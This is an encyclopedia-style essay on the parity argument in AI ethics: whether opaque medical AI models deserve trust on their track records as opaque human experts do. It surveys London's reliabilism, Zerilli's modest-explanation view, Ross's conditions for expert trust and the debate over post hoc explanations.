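# The parity argument: if opaque human experts are trusted on their record, should opaque AI models be?

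## The argument and its premises

The parity argument, from the ethics of artificial intelligence, concerns whether people should refuse to trust an AI model because it cannot explain its outputs. Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest scan and calls a small shadow suspicious. When asked why, the radiologist says that the edge of the shadow looks wrong, and admits that the rest is a feel for such images built up over twenty years. An AI model trained on many thousands of past scans flags the same shadow, but gives only a score and no reason. If the two have been right equally often in the past, a hospital that acts on the radiologist's opinion and ignores the model's output needs a reason for treating them differently.

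The argument has four premises:

1. Some expert judgment is opaque: the people who need to assess it cannot follow what actually caused it.
2. People have good reason to trust such judgment on its track record, meaning past judgments checked against what turned out to be true.
3. Some AI models are no more opaque than these experts and have track records at least as good.
4. No other difference between the experts and the models matters to whether they deserve trust.

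It follows that refusing to trust those models for lack of an explanation is a double standard, because it demands more of them than of human experts without a relevant difference between the two.

The conclusion is fairly narrow, since a hospital may still turn down a model with a poor record, or one whose makers tested it on a different sort of patient. Premise 4 is very broad, since a single relevant difference is enough to defeat it. Some versions of the argument leave this premise unstated. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues hold that we should expect the same modest kind of explanation from models as from experts. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill reconstructs their version in two steps: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. The second step holds only if AI and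 human decision makers don't differ in any relevant way besides transparency.

The argument has opponents. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) report in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that some experts want to ban opaque systems from high-stakes decisions altogether. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* is more permissive and allows a physician to use such a system under two conditions. One is that the physician can independently confirm the result, as a writer can confirm a spelling checker's correction.

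### Three ways an expert can be opaque

The argument depends on cases in which experts cannot explain how they reached their judgments. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that intensive-care specialists rely partly on intuition and implicit bias when deciding whom to admit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the general phenomenon *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people can use but cannot put fully into words. Most people can recognise a face or drive through traffic, but hardly anyone could write down the rules for doing so.

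Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, illustrated the point in an interview for the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. He wrote a "2" and asked what made it a two. When pressed, people name some features, but Hinton could produce other twos that have none of them. He thinks a radiologist reading a scan is in the same position. The example also shows that tacit knowledge is usually a matter of degree, since people can say something about what makes a two and the radiologist can at least point to the shadow.

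In other cases, the expert can explain a judgment, but a layperson cannot follow the explanation. An oncologist may be able to explain exactly why one drug suits a tumour better than another, while the patient understands none of it. This judgment is opaque only to the patient, since another oncologist can check the reasoning and give a second opinion. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction for machines. The person affected by an automated decision often cannot know how the system reached it, and where the system learns from data, the expert typically cannot either.

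Very often, people also don't ask an expert for reasons. A family doctor reads the last line of the radiologist's report and acts on it. The radiologist may have had good reasons and might have given them readily if asked.

Patients often cannot follow a doctor's reasoning, and doctors often do not ask for a colleague's, but such cases are weak evidence for premise 1, that medicine already relies on opaque judgment. An oncologist whose colleagues can check the reasoning is a poor match for a model that its own makers cannot follow. The comparison has to rest on experts who could not explain the full basis of their judgment to anyone, however competent the listener.

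### Why a model is opaque to its makers

Older programs were easier to follow. As *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine* describes, the designer of a program to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, might write rules about asymmetry and irregular borders. Anyone could look up which rule had applied. With deep learning, the designer supplies correctly labelled images of confirmed melanomas and harmless marks, and the computer forms its own rules for telling them apart.

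The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. The image enters as a list of numbers recording the colour and brightness of each point. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called parameters, combines the results and passes them on. The last layer produces a score. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the scores are useless. The training algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct labels, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this a very large number of times. No one chooses the final value of any parameter, and no single parameter need stand for "irregular border".

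The makers can therefore inspect every number in the model and still not know why it flagged a particular image. Hatherley and colleagues, following Anders Søgaard, distinguish two kinds of opacity. *Training opacity* means that experts cannot say how the data led to the model's parameters, which are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. *Inference opacity* means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, because the calculation involves far more numbers than a person can hold in mind. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who said in 2024, "we don't understand how neural networks work."

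Commercial secrecy is a separate cause of opacity, with a different remedy. Some American defendants have asked to see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that assesses whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample, and its manufacturer has refused, citing trade secrets. A court could in principle end that kind of opacity by ordering disclosure. Disclosure would do little to make a deep learning model less opaque, because even the manufacturer can understand almost none of what would be disclosed. The legal scholar Nutter made this argument in 2019, in work that *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* discusses.

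### What a track record measures

Premise 2 draws on reliabilism, the view that a source's reliability can justify a belief even if the believer does not know how the source works. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) quotes a medical example from the ethicist Alex John London, who notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism.

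For a scan, the check on a judgment is a biopsy or the later course of the illness. Two figures summarise the results. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the judge detects, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that the judge correctly clears. A single figure for accuracy can badly mislead. Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom 50 have cancer:

| Judge | Cancers detected (of 50) | Healthy patients cleared (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right overall |
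|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 40 | 855 | 80% | 90% | 89.5% |
| Model | 45 | 760 | 90% | 80% | 80.5% |
| Someone who clears everybody | 0 | 950 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

The judge who never finds a cancer has the highest accuracy in the table. Compared with the other judge, the model catches five more cancers but raises 95 more false alarms, so whether its record is "at least as good" depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy patient. Premise 3 is straightforward only where the model does at least as well on both missed cases and false alarms.

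A record also has to come from cases like the one at hand. American courts have largely admitted evidence from TrueAllele based on validation studies, without examining the code, which is close to applying premise 2. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* sets out the analysis of the legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried, who thinks the courts were right to admit it. But Imwinkelried adds that how well a defendant can assess the program from the studies depends on their number and quality, and on how closely the test conditions resemble those of the case. The same caution applies to the record of a radiologist who moves to a hospital with very different patients.

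### Kinds of explanation

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. A *reasons explanation* gives the considerations behind a decision, as people do in ordinary life. A radiologist might say that a shadow has an irregular edge and was not there last year. Zerilli and colleagues call this an "intentional-stance explanation". A *design explanation* describes how the system is built and how its parts produced the output. It would trace a model's score through the layers of its network, or a radiologist's judgment through the brain. Hospitals don't ask radiologists for explanations of this second kind.

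Premise 3 looks strong if the measure is design explanation, since neither the radiologist nor the model comes with a usable one for the judgment about the shadow. It looks weak if the measure is reasons explanation, because the radiologist gives a partial one and the model's output in the example includes none.

Software can fill that gap with a *post hoc explanation*, an explanation produced after the judgment. A common type for images is the saliency map, an overlay that highlights the areas that most influenced the output. The radiologist's remark about the edge is also post hoc, because it came only when the colleague asked. A post hoc explanation may not name the factors that caused the judgment, and its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it does.

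Critics say that post hoc explanations of models are not faithful enough. Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the model itself and make the model unnecessary. This test is severe, since an explanation that correctly names the two features behind most of a score may be useful even if it omits the rest. Hatherley and colleagues reply with their own parity claim, that human experts' explanations often fail to match the process behind their judgments, "yet we confidently rely on them regardless." If they are right about the experts, the radiologist's advantage is smaller than it appears.

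### The argument in public

Hinton has made the best-known public statements of the argument. At a G7 conference on AI in Montreal in December 2018, he told an interviewer it would be "a complete disaster" for regulators to insist on explanations from AI systems. He said that people who hire someone rely partly on gut feeling, and that demanding an explanation forces them "to make up a story". He thought regulators should instead look at performance, as they would with people. Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge called this a dangerous position, arguing that technical decisions have social and political implications from the start. She was objecting to engineers who treat policy as somebody else's business, and did not address the comparison with human hiring.

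The essay *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes in full a later statement of the argument, in which Hinton described a cancer patient choosing between an opaque AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether the patient would want the law to forbid the AI surgeon. The example is persuasive partly because of what it takes for granted. Hinton gave the AI the better record, though the parity argument requires only an equal one, so a patient who insists on the human gives up ten percentage points in the chance of a cure. He also took the 90% as given, without asking who measured it or on which patients. Finally, he asked only about a ban, and someone could oppose a ban and still think that an unexplained system deserves closer supervision than a surgeon does.

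Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the comparison in May 2024 to defend the release of new models. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, was interviewing him for a summit in Geneva (transcript: Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). After Altman said that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the problem of working out what happens inside a model, Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. Altman replied, "We don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level," but said that people can still follow rules and explain why they think something. He added that the models' behaviour was extremely well characterised.

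This reply combines two arguments. The first is that nobody can read a brain neuron by neuron, which shows only that people lack design explanations of one another. The second is that a person can say why they think something. This appeals to reasons explanations, and it helps the case for models only if a model's stated reasons are worth about as much as a person's. Later in the same interview, Altman said it is a mistake to assume that these systems think as humans do, and described treating them as "an alien intelligence". If he is right, this may be the sort of difference that premise 4 rules out.

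*AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the human brain is a black box and that medicine has worked with such boxes for millennia. But the article argues that an opaque person differs from an opaque algorithm partly because we can talk with the person and probe their decision.

Even if the parity argument succeeds, it does not settle which standard should change. A hospital could end the unequal treatment by accepting models on tested sensitivity and specificity alone, or by requiring its radiologists to record their reasons at the time and compare every reading with the eventual diagnosis. Demanding an explanation is also not always a double standard. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes that opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI in mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. If human loan officers must meet that requirement too,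 applying it to a model treats both alike.

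## The view that proven accuracy is enough for experts and models alike

The ethicist Alex John London has given the best-known defence of premise 2, that a good track record is reason enough for trust. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They describe London as the figurehead of the "reliabilist" camp, which puts accuracy first. They place Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, on the other side.

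### London's argument

London's 2019 argument begins with the seemingly reasonable demand that a computer giving medical advice should be able to answer questions about it as a specialist would. A doctor can ask a specialist whether they considered a certain finding and what difference it made, and can expect an answer grounded in medical knowledge.

London replies with Aristotle's example of the "empiric", who has long experience and gets good results but has no theory of why they occur. The empiric knows, for example, that eating chicken keeps people healthy. A pure theorist knows that lean meat is healthy but can do little with this without knowing which meats are lean. A full productive science, or *techne*, combines the two and recommends chicken because it is lean. Aristotle observed that empirics often do better in practice than people who have only the theory.

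Structural engineering comes close to the ideal of a *techne*. An engineer knows the materials and loads, can calculate how a design will behave, and can tell a client why a pillar has to stand where it does and what else could change to save money. Such explanations let outsiders judge the decision and hold the engineer responsible for avoidable errors. If medicine were like this, an opaque model would seem a poor substitute for an expert.

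London thinks medicine is very different because its knowledge of causes is patchy. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without knowing why it works. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The investigators stopped the trial early because more of them were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

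London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, a careful test of whether something works is worth more than a theory of why it should. He extends this point from treatments to doctors. Patients in a clinic often differ from the people in trials, for example by being older or having several illnesses at once. Doctors adjust for this from experience, and it may be unclear what information they are using or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. London likens this judgment to a trained network of associations "in the clinician's head that is opaque and often inaccessible to others" (quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*).

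On this view, an opaque model is not radically new in medicine, and London would have it regulated much like a drug. Its makers would state its intended task. Testers would try it on several groups of patients, look for conditions in which its accuracy breaks down, and compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep auditing it and discourage untested uses.

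A well-known case from pneumonia care shows why the restriction to a stated use matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues concluded that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Caruana's group therefore preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the network had correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for deciding who needs care. This is a fair reply, but somebody has to notice the difference. The network's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The researchers found the pattern in a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data, and inferred that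 the network had learned it too.

### The price of insisting on an explanation

London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. An invented example illustrates his concern. A programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer, and can choose between two readers. Both correctly clear 95% of the healthy people.

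| Reader | Sensitivity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 90% | 54 | 6 | 497 |
| Explainable | 80% | 48 | 12 | 497 |

Choosing the explainable reader leaves six more people with an undetected cancer. London objects to choosing the less accurate reader, whether it is a person or a computer, so the objection also applies to a hospital that prefers a respected radiologist to more sensitive software.

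The explanations might still make up for the explainable reader's lower accuracy. If doctors could use them to catch six of the twelve missed cancers without raising more false alarms, the two readers would miss the same number. A missed cancer is also not always fatal, since some are found later while they are still treatable. A gap of this size is hard to establish. If each reader had examined a separate group containing 60 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in favour of the explainable reader to about 23 in favour of the opaque one. A hospital would need far more than one round of screening to show that preferring the explainable reader was causing deaths.

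Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explainability can never improve on the best available accuracy, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms and the best of them can at most equal the best overall. That is true, but it doesn't show that there is a gap, or how large it is. Hospitals also choose among the few products on sale, and the most accurate of those may be explainable. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, expect the loss of accuracy to be greatest for images and genetic sequences, where the data are most complex. They expect little or no loss where a model works from a few meaningful facts in a patient's record.

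Babic and colleagues also make an exception to the priority of accuracy. If a system predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would give up some accuracy for a model whose rules everyone can see in advance. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* similarly accepts London's comparison when only medical outcomes matter, but asks for traceable reasons when a decision depends on a patient's values or on fair distribution. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when hospitals allocate scarce resources. These exceptions fit the logic of London's view, because no later test can show who should have had the dialysis machine in the way that a biopsy can show whether a reader was right about a tumour.

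### Opaque treatments and opaque judgments

London's examples mix two kinds of opacity. Nobody fully knows why lithium works, and nobody can fully say why the experienced clinician judged as they did. Either kind can occur without the other. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium according to a guideline is using an opaque treatment, but the judgment is easy to follow because trials have shown that lithium helps people with the patient's diagnosis. An engineer with a bad feeling about a bridge is making an opaque judgment about something whose physics is well understood.

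Lithium is therefore no evidence that doctors' judgments are opaque. Berman Chan makes a closely related reply to London in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows the main factors behind the decision, such as the patient's diagnosis, the kind of people in the trials and the success rate. A doctor who follows an opaque model may know the probability that a treatment will work, but not which facts about the patient led the model to recommend it.

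A comparison in Blackman and Veerapen's review has the same weakness. They point out that patients consent to treatment after a diagnosis of "idiopathic" illness (one with no known cause), and argue that a diagnosis from an opaque model is no greater obstacle to consent. But a doctor who calls an illness idiopathic can usually explain that judgment by saying which causes the tests have excluded.

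The lithium example does support the general principle that good evidence that something works can justify using it before anyone knows how. A defender of opaque models can apply this principle to the model itself, treating it like a drug or a laboratory test. The doctor's decision to act on the model's output is then as easy to follow as the psychiatrist's decision to prescribe lithium, because the software flagged the scan and, in trials on similar patients, it found 90% of cancers and cleared 95% of healthy people. Babic and colleagues make roughly this argument when they compare medical AI to a "credence good", something people use because they trust someone else's assessment of it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug and rely on its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

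This is a better argument than the appeal to associations in the clinician's head. London says it may be unclear whether those associations are accurate, and if nobody has checked them, they are a poor precedent for trusting anything on its record. But the better argument has little to do with human experts, since a hospital could accept an opaque model on these grounds even if radiologists could fully explain every judgment.

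The argument depends on how much a model is like a drug. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, objects that a drug's mechanism stays the same, whereas some AI systems keep changing. A *locked* system stops learning after its initial training, but an *adaptive* one keeps changing as new data come in, even after approval. The objection is serious for an adaptive system, because the trial tested an earlier version. It is much weaker for a locked system that reads one standard kind of scan, though Stier adds that some future systems may also draw on new sources of data. Human experts also change as they learn, age and take up new habits.

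Stier also argues that a system's success across a population of patients doesn't guarantee success for an individual patient, and that this matters more when nobody understands the algorithm. The same is true of lithium, which doesn't help everyone. But a drug trial tests one treatment on many people, while a model's record averages over thousands of different answers. A model with a high average can still do badly on one type of patient, and testers will find this only if they examine that group separately. Blackman and Veerapen suggest that doctors compare their patient with the people in the training data. That works for age or ethnicity, but not for a characteristic that nobody recorded.

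### Models that pass the same tests

London's proposal also assumes that testing will reveal the differences that matter. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) presents a theorem to the contrary. In it, a reliable model and a compromised one have identical accuracy on the tests and identical calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often things happen. The two models still differ in accuracy in actual use, and a check on their explanations can tell them apart.

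Suppose one model has learned to recognise tumours, while another has learned to recognise a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the images of its sickest patients. The two models score the same on that hospital's images, but the second fails elsewhere. *Explainable AI* (2026) similarly objects that what it calls "trust by performance" leaves people unsure where a model stops being valid and how it will fail.

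The theorem shows that such pairs can exist, but they may be rare. London asks for tests at several hospitals, which would probably expose the model's reliance on the scanner mark. A human expert with a good record could also have learned the wrong cue. Still, inspecting the model's workings could reveal the fault before any patient depended on the result, provided the explanation was faithful to the model.

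Reliabilists can also look at more than test scores. *Beyond transparency* (2025) proposes "reliability indicators", which include the methods used to build and maintain an algorithm, the competence of the people involved and the research culture they work in. One of its cases is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. The algorithm is unreliable by these indicators, so transparency would not be enough to justify believing its verdicts, even for someone who understood exactly how it worked.

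Some defenders of transparency accept much of this view. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, grant that testers can establish a model's reliability and fairness by comparing enough of its outputs with existing data. They instead defend transparency by arguing that doctors can learn from a model's reasons and improve their own judgment.

### The layperson and the specialist

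Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that the debate compares AI with the wrong people. Both sides usually take ordinary reasoners as the standard. We expect ordinary reasoners to explain themselves in terms most people can understand, but we don't expect this of specialists. People evacuate because of a hurricane forecast without understanding meteorology, and a patient would need something like a medical education to fully follow a doctor's reasoning.

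Ross builds on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that laypeople can have good reason to accept an expert's belief even if they have not examined the evidence, could not competently do so, and might not understand it if they tried. For Ross, this trust depends on institutions that examine and license experts and can take the licence away, and on large numbers of independently trained experts regularly reaching the same conclusion, more than on the expert's good character. She regards transparency as a proxy for trustworthiness, so people may not need it if they can establish that a model is trustworthy in some other way.

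She then adapts Hardwig's conditions to opaque models:

- No human or transparent model has performed the task on the scale intended for the opaque one.
- No transparent model is practically capable of performing it.
- Nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available.

These conditions are strict, and Ross expects them to count against many systems already in use. Under her final guidelines, opacity raises no ethical concern if a decision could not seriously affect anyone's welfare. If it could, people should ask whether a transparent process, human or AI, would do the job equally well, in fairness as well as accuracy. They should consider an opaque model only if the answer is no. Even then, the benefits of success have to outweigh both the downsides of failure and the downsides of not doing the task at all. Ross also wants humans to stay involved to make value judgments,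 weigh downsides that have no common measure, and watch for bias.

The obvious objection, already raised against the oncologist example, is that nobody can check a deep learning model's reasoning the way a specialist's colleagues can check the specialist's. Those colleagues also largely make up the boards that license specialists.

Ross admits that certification is harder to copy than other features of the relationship, and that society's experience with opaque AI has been short and "checkered". She proposes letting other models take over part of the colleagues' role. Developers would build several opaque models with different designs, train them on different data and see whether they reach the same decision. She thinks there may be no better way to establish that an opaque model is trustworthy.

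Agreement between models can be very strong evidence that they are right. Suppose three models each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right and their errors are independent. All three will be right in 72.9% of cases and wrong in 0.1%, so a unanimous verdict will be wrong only about once in 730 times. But if the three always make the same mistakes, a unanimous verdict will be wrong one time in ten, as often as a single model. Training the models on different data should make shared mistakes less common, although if the same doctors label all the data, they may put the same mistakes into every set. Checking whether models agree also can't fully replace a colleague, who can notice that someone has reached the right answer for a bad reason.

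Ross's suggestion for replacing a profession's long history is weaker. She proposes, while calling any such substitute highly speculative, that people might measure a model's history in *epochs*, or complete passes through its training data. But a profession earns trust over time because its members make predictions about new cases and could turn out wrong, and repeated passes through the same examples don't test a model in that way.

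Ross's guidelines do not clearly support the parity argument when the expert and the model have equally good records. The guidelines favour a transparent process over an opaque one that does the job equally well, so they favour a radiologist whose reasoning colleagues can follow. A radiologist who relies on a feel for images that no colleague can follow loses this advantage. But Ross's model of a layperson deferring to a specialist does not fit that case, because the judgment is opaque to other specialists too.

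### Experts who check the results

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed et al. (2026) answer the objection about colleagues differently. They keep human experts as checkers, but have them check a model's results instead of its reasoning.

They begin by arguing that explanations meant for users fail, because an explanation that is faithful to a complex model tends to be too complicated for users to follow, and one that is simple enough tends to misrepresent the model. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations did not help them recognise that a model was biased. They propose separating the practical question of whether to rely on a system from the scientific question of how it works. Qualified experts would answer the practical question by testing the system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and would then certify the system. Users would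 rely on the certificate much as they rely on other professional advice. They give the example of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used for decades without fully understanding how it works.

Afroogh and colleagues also appeal to parity, noting that people can trust human decisions even though the brain is largely opaque at the biological level. Their argument has the same limit as Altman's remark about neurons, since it concerns only design explanations.

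The group limits its criticism to post hoc explanations meant to win users' trust. It accepts that explanation tools help developers find faults, and says simple, understandable models could be preferred where they perform adequately. It also wants research into how opaque models work to continue.

Verification of this kind works better for a system than for a single case. A panel can compare a thousand past outputs with biopsy results and certify the system that produced them. Checking one new output against established knowledge is much harder, especially where the model is most valuable, as when it flags a shadow that every radiologist would have passed over. If a radiologist can confirm the finding on a second look, the model is being used like a spelling checker, which even Chan allows. If not, the radiologist has only the system's record to go on until the biopsy results arrive.

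## The view that experts and models owe the same modest kind of explanation

London would not require an explanation wherever careful testing has shown that a model works. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, instead want people to have a right to an explanation of the decisions that algorithms make about them. They think it should be the kind that human decision makers already give, a short account of the main reasons.

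Zerilli and colleagues were responding to official proposals that asked for much fuller explanations. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI called "full technical transparency" imperative in some fields, such as medicine, law and finance. It said regulators must be able to require more transparent systems in these fields, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate, and it accepted that neural networks might have to wait. Zerilli and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, nobody has ever required human decision makers to reveal how their brains produced a decision. In their view, the committee was holding machines to a standard that people could not meet.

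### Reasons and machinery

The argument begins with what people use explanations for. Philosophers distinguish *practical reason*, which concerns what to do, from *theoretical reason*, which concerns what to believe. Someone may spend months deciding which house to buy and then, when a friend asks why, name one decisive factor and briefly defend it. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of official decisions have the same form. A judge passing sentence has more to consider than a house buyer, but is also giving reasons for an action. Technical detail beyond those reasons would only make the decision harder to understand.

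Reasons explanations and design explanations correspond to two of the three "stances", or levels of explanation, that Zerilli and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The table applies all three to the suspicious shadow on a scan.

| Stance | What it describes | The radiologist | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Matter and physical forces | Chemical and electrical changes in the brain | Currents in the computer's chips |
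| Design | How the parts work together | How the visual system processes the image | How each layer transforms the numbers it receives |
| Intentional | Reasons | The edge is irregular and the shadow is new | The edge and the recent growth raised the score |

Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explains her decision very well without any mention of neurons. They think people can take the intentional stance towards a computer too, although its "reasons" will be factors and their weights instead of beliefs and desires.

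They also accept that reasons may be only a useful simplification of what goes on in a brain. But if Mary stayed at home to avoid a former boyfriend, the explanation about saving is false, however natural it sounds.

The argument fits a judge's sentencing decision better than a diagnosis. When a radiologist calls a shadow suspicious, the first question is whether to believe it is cancer. Zerilli and colleagues could answer that a hospital wants the diagnosis to decide on treatment, just as a parole board wants a prediction of reoffending to decide on release. Still, a doctor deciding whether to believe the diagnosis may need to know more than a patient who wants to know why surgery is necessary.

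Inspectors may need even more explanation. Zerilli and colleagues quote draft guidance on the EU's data protection law. The guidance said that a complex mathematical explanation is not generally relevant, but that organisations should provide one if experts need it to verify how a system decides. An engineer who suspects that a model has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of tumours needs a design explanation, even if a patient would not understand it. The modest standard is therefore more convincing as an account of what hospitals owe patients than as a limit on what inspectors may ask for.

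### An example from car insurance

To show what a model's reasons could look like, Zerilli and colleagues reproduce some examples by Reuben Binns and colleagues. An insurer's software has predicted a driver's risk of an accident, and the driver has not qualified for the cheapest price. The software could explain this in four styles:

- An *input influence* explanation lists the factors and how strongly each affected the prediction. The driver's age and experience lowered the risk a lot, while frequent night trips raised it.
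- A *demographic* explanation gives figures for similar people. For example, 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified for the cheapest price.
- A *case-based* explanation describes a similar customer. Claire, aged 38, drove 850 miles a month, made a quarter of her trips at night, and had an accident the following year.
- A *sensitivity* explanation says what would have changed the result. The driver would have qualified if no more than 10% of the driving had been at night.

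Zerilli and colleagues think the input influence and sensitivity styles of explanation come closest to ordinary reasons, and they compare a list of weighted factors to a judge's remarks on sentencing. Software can produce such a list without examining the network's internal workings. It runs slightly altered versions of the driver's details through the model, records how the result changes, and builds a simple approximation of the model that holds for similar drivers.

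Anyone with access to the model can check a sensitivity explanation, which gives it an advantage over most human reasons. They can enter the same driver's details with less night driving and see whether the price falls. Nobody can run the same test on a human underwriter, who would remember the first decision.

It is less clear how well this would work for the shadow on the scan. The insurance model uses facts that already have names, such as age and miles driven. An image model starts from the brightness of thousands of points, and telling a doctor which points mattered doesn't explain that the edge looks irregular. The explanations Zerilli and colleagues want are therefore easiest to produce for models that work from ordinary records. According to Babic and colleagues, these models would also lose little accuracy if their makers kept them simple enough to read.

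### The same audits for people and machines

Zerilli and colleagues think a modest explanation should come with other checks, and they distinguish two kinds of audit. A *performance-based* audit examines results. It may include independent reviews, annual reports, published reasons for decisions, and compulsory further training for people or updates for software. An *accreditation-based* audit checks only whether the decision maker has the right credentials, such as a degree or, for software, a certificate issued before purchase.

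Whether a certificate is enough should depend on the stakes. It may be enough for software that recommends films, but medical screening and parole also call for close monitoring of results. The same rule applies to people, so a hospital that closely monitors its screening model could not treat a medical degree as sufficient proof that its radiologists read scans well.

Zerilli and colleagues reject several reasons for asking more of machines, including that one algorithm can affect many people and that nobody can punish it. Another is that many official decisions go through committees, whose members have to justify their views to each other. They doubt that this makes the justifications any good, and cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even one as empty as having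 to make copies. This is weak evidence about committees, because the empty reason stopped helping when the person wanted to copy 20 pages instead of five, so people seem to listen more carefully when more is at stake.

Zerilli and colleagues add that it is unfair to compare one machine with a whole group of people. But a hospital choosing between a model and a panel of radiologists could reply that those are its actual options.

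### What follows if models are better than doctors

Zerilli and colleagues concede that if AI became considerably more accurate and less discriminatory than people, it would probably be right to hold it to a stricter standard than any human has to meet. Efficiency aside, they see little reason to adopt a tool that is no more accurate or fair than the people it replaces, so the rules should bring out the best that the technology can do.

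Models now meet the accuracy half of this condition on some diagnostic tests. In April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues published a study of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. According to A2 Independent's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, o1 was right on 78% of complex published cases and outperformed experienced doctors in diagnosing real emergency patients. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that five of the six experiments took the doctors' scores from earlier publications, which used different cases. The objection does not apply to the emergency experiment, which allenlimd calls well engineered. These results do not show that the model discriminates less than doctors do. They also cover only diagnosis, and doctors still have to decide how to treat the patient.

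Even when a model meets both parts of the condition, the concession justifies less than it seems to. Suppose radiologists find 80% of cancers and the best models find 95%. A regulator could reasonably reject a new model that finds only 80%, even though it matches the radiologists. This does treat the model and the radiologists unequally, but the reason is that better models are available, not that the model is opaque.

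Zerilli and colleagues do not extend the concession to explanation, because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could become more transparent than people. Making hospitals give up accuracy for explanations would also lose part of the advantage that justified the stricter standard. But if researchers learn to trace a model's decisions more fully than anyone can trace a person's, the same reasoning would support asking for fuller explanations of those decisions too.

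### Buckner's charge of comparative bias

The double standard may be part of a wider bias in how people compare minds. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) draws on animal research, including studies that compared children with chimpanzees but tested the children on a caregiver's lap and the chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the habit of measuring other minds by human standards while exaggerating how well people meet them.

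Comparisons between people and neural networks contain similar mistakes. The networks have to choose a label for each image from a list, whereas people can normally dismiss an image as nonsense. Critics have overlooked this difference when they took the definite labels that networks often put on seemingly meaningless patterns as proof that the networks do not really recognise anything. When the psychologists Zhou and Firestone gave people a list too, those people could predict the networks' labels very accurately. A hospital would make the same mistake if it let its radiologists set difficult scans aside but counted the model's forced answer on every one.

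Buckner thinks people also make an unfair comparison when they call networks opaque. Researchers can search for the image that most strongly activates a single unit inside a network, and this has produced strange mixtures such as "pig-snails". Nobody reports anything like this when describing their own thoughts. But when researchers applied the technique to neurons in a living monkey, the images were just as strange. A fair comparison would be between the inside of a network and the inside of a brain, or between a network's justifications and a person's.

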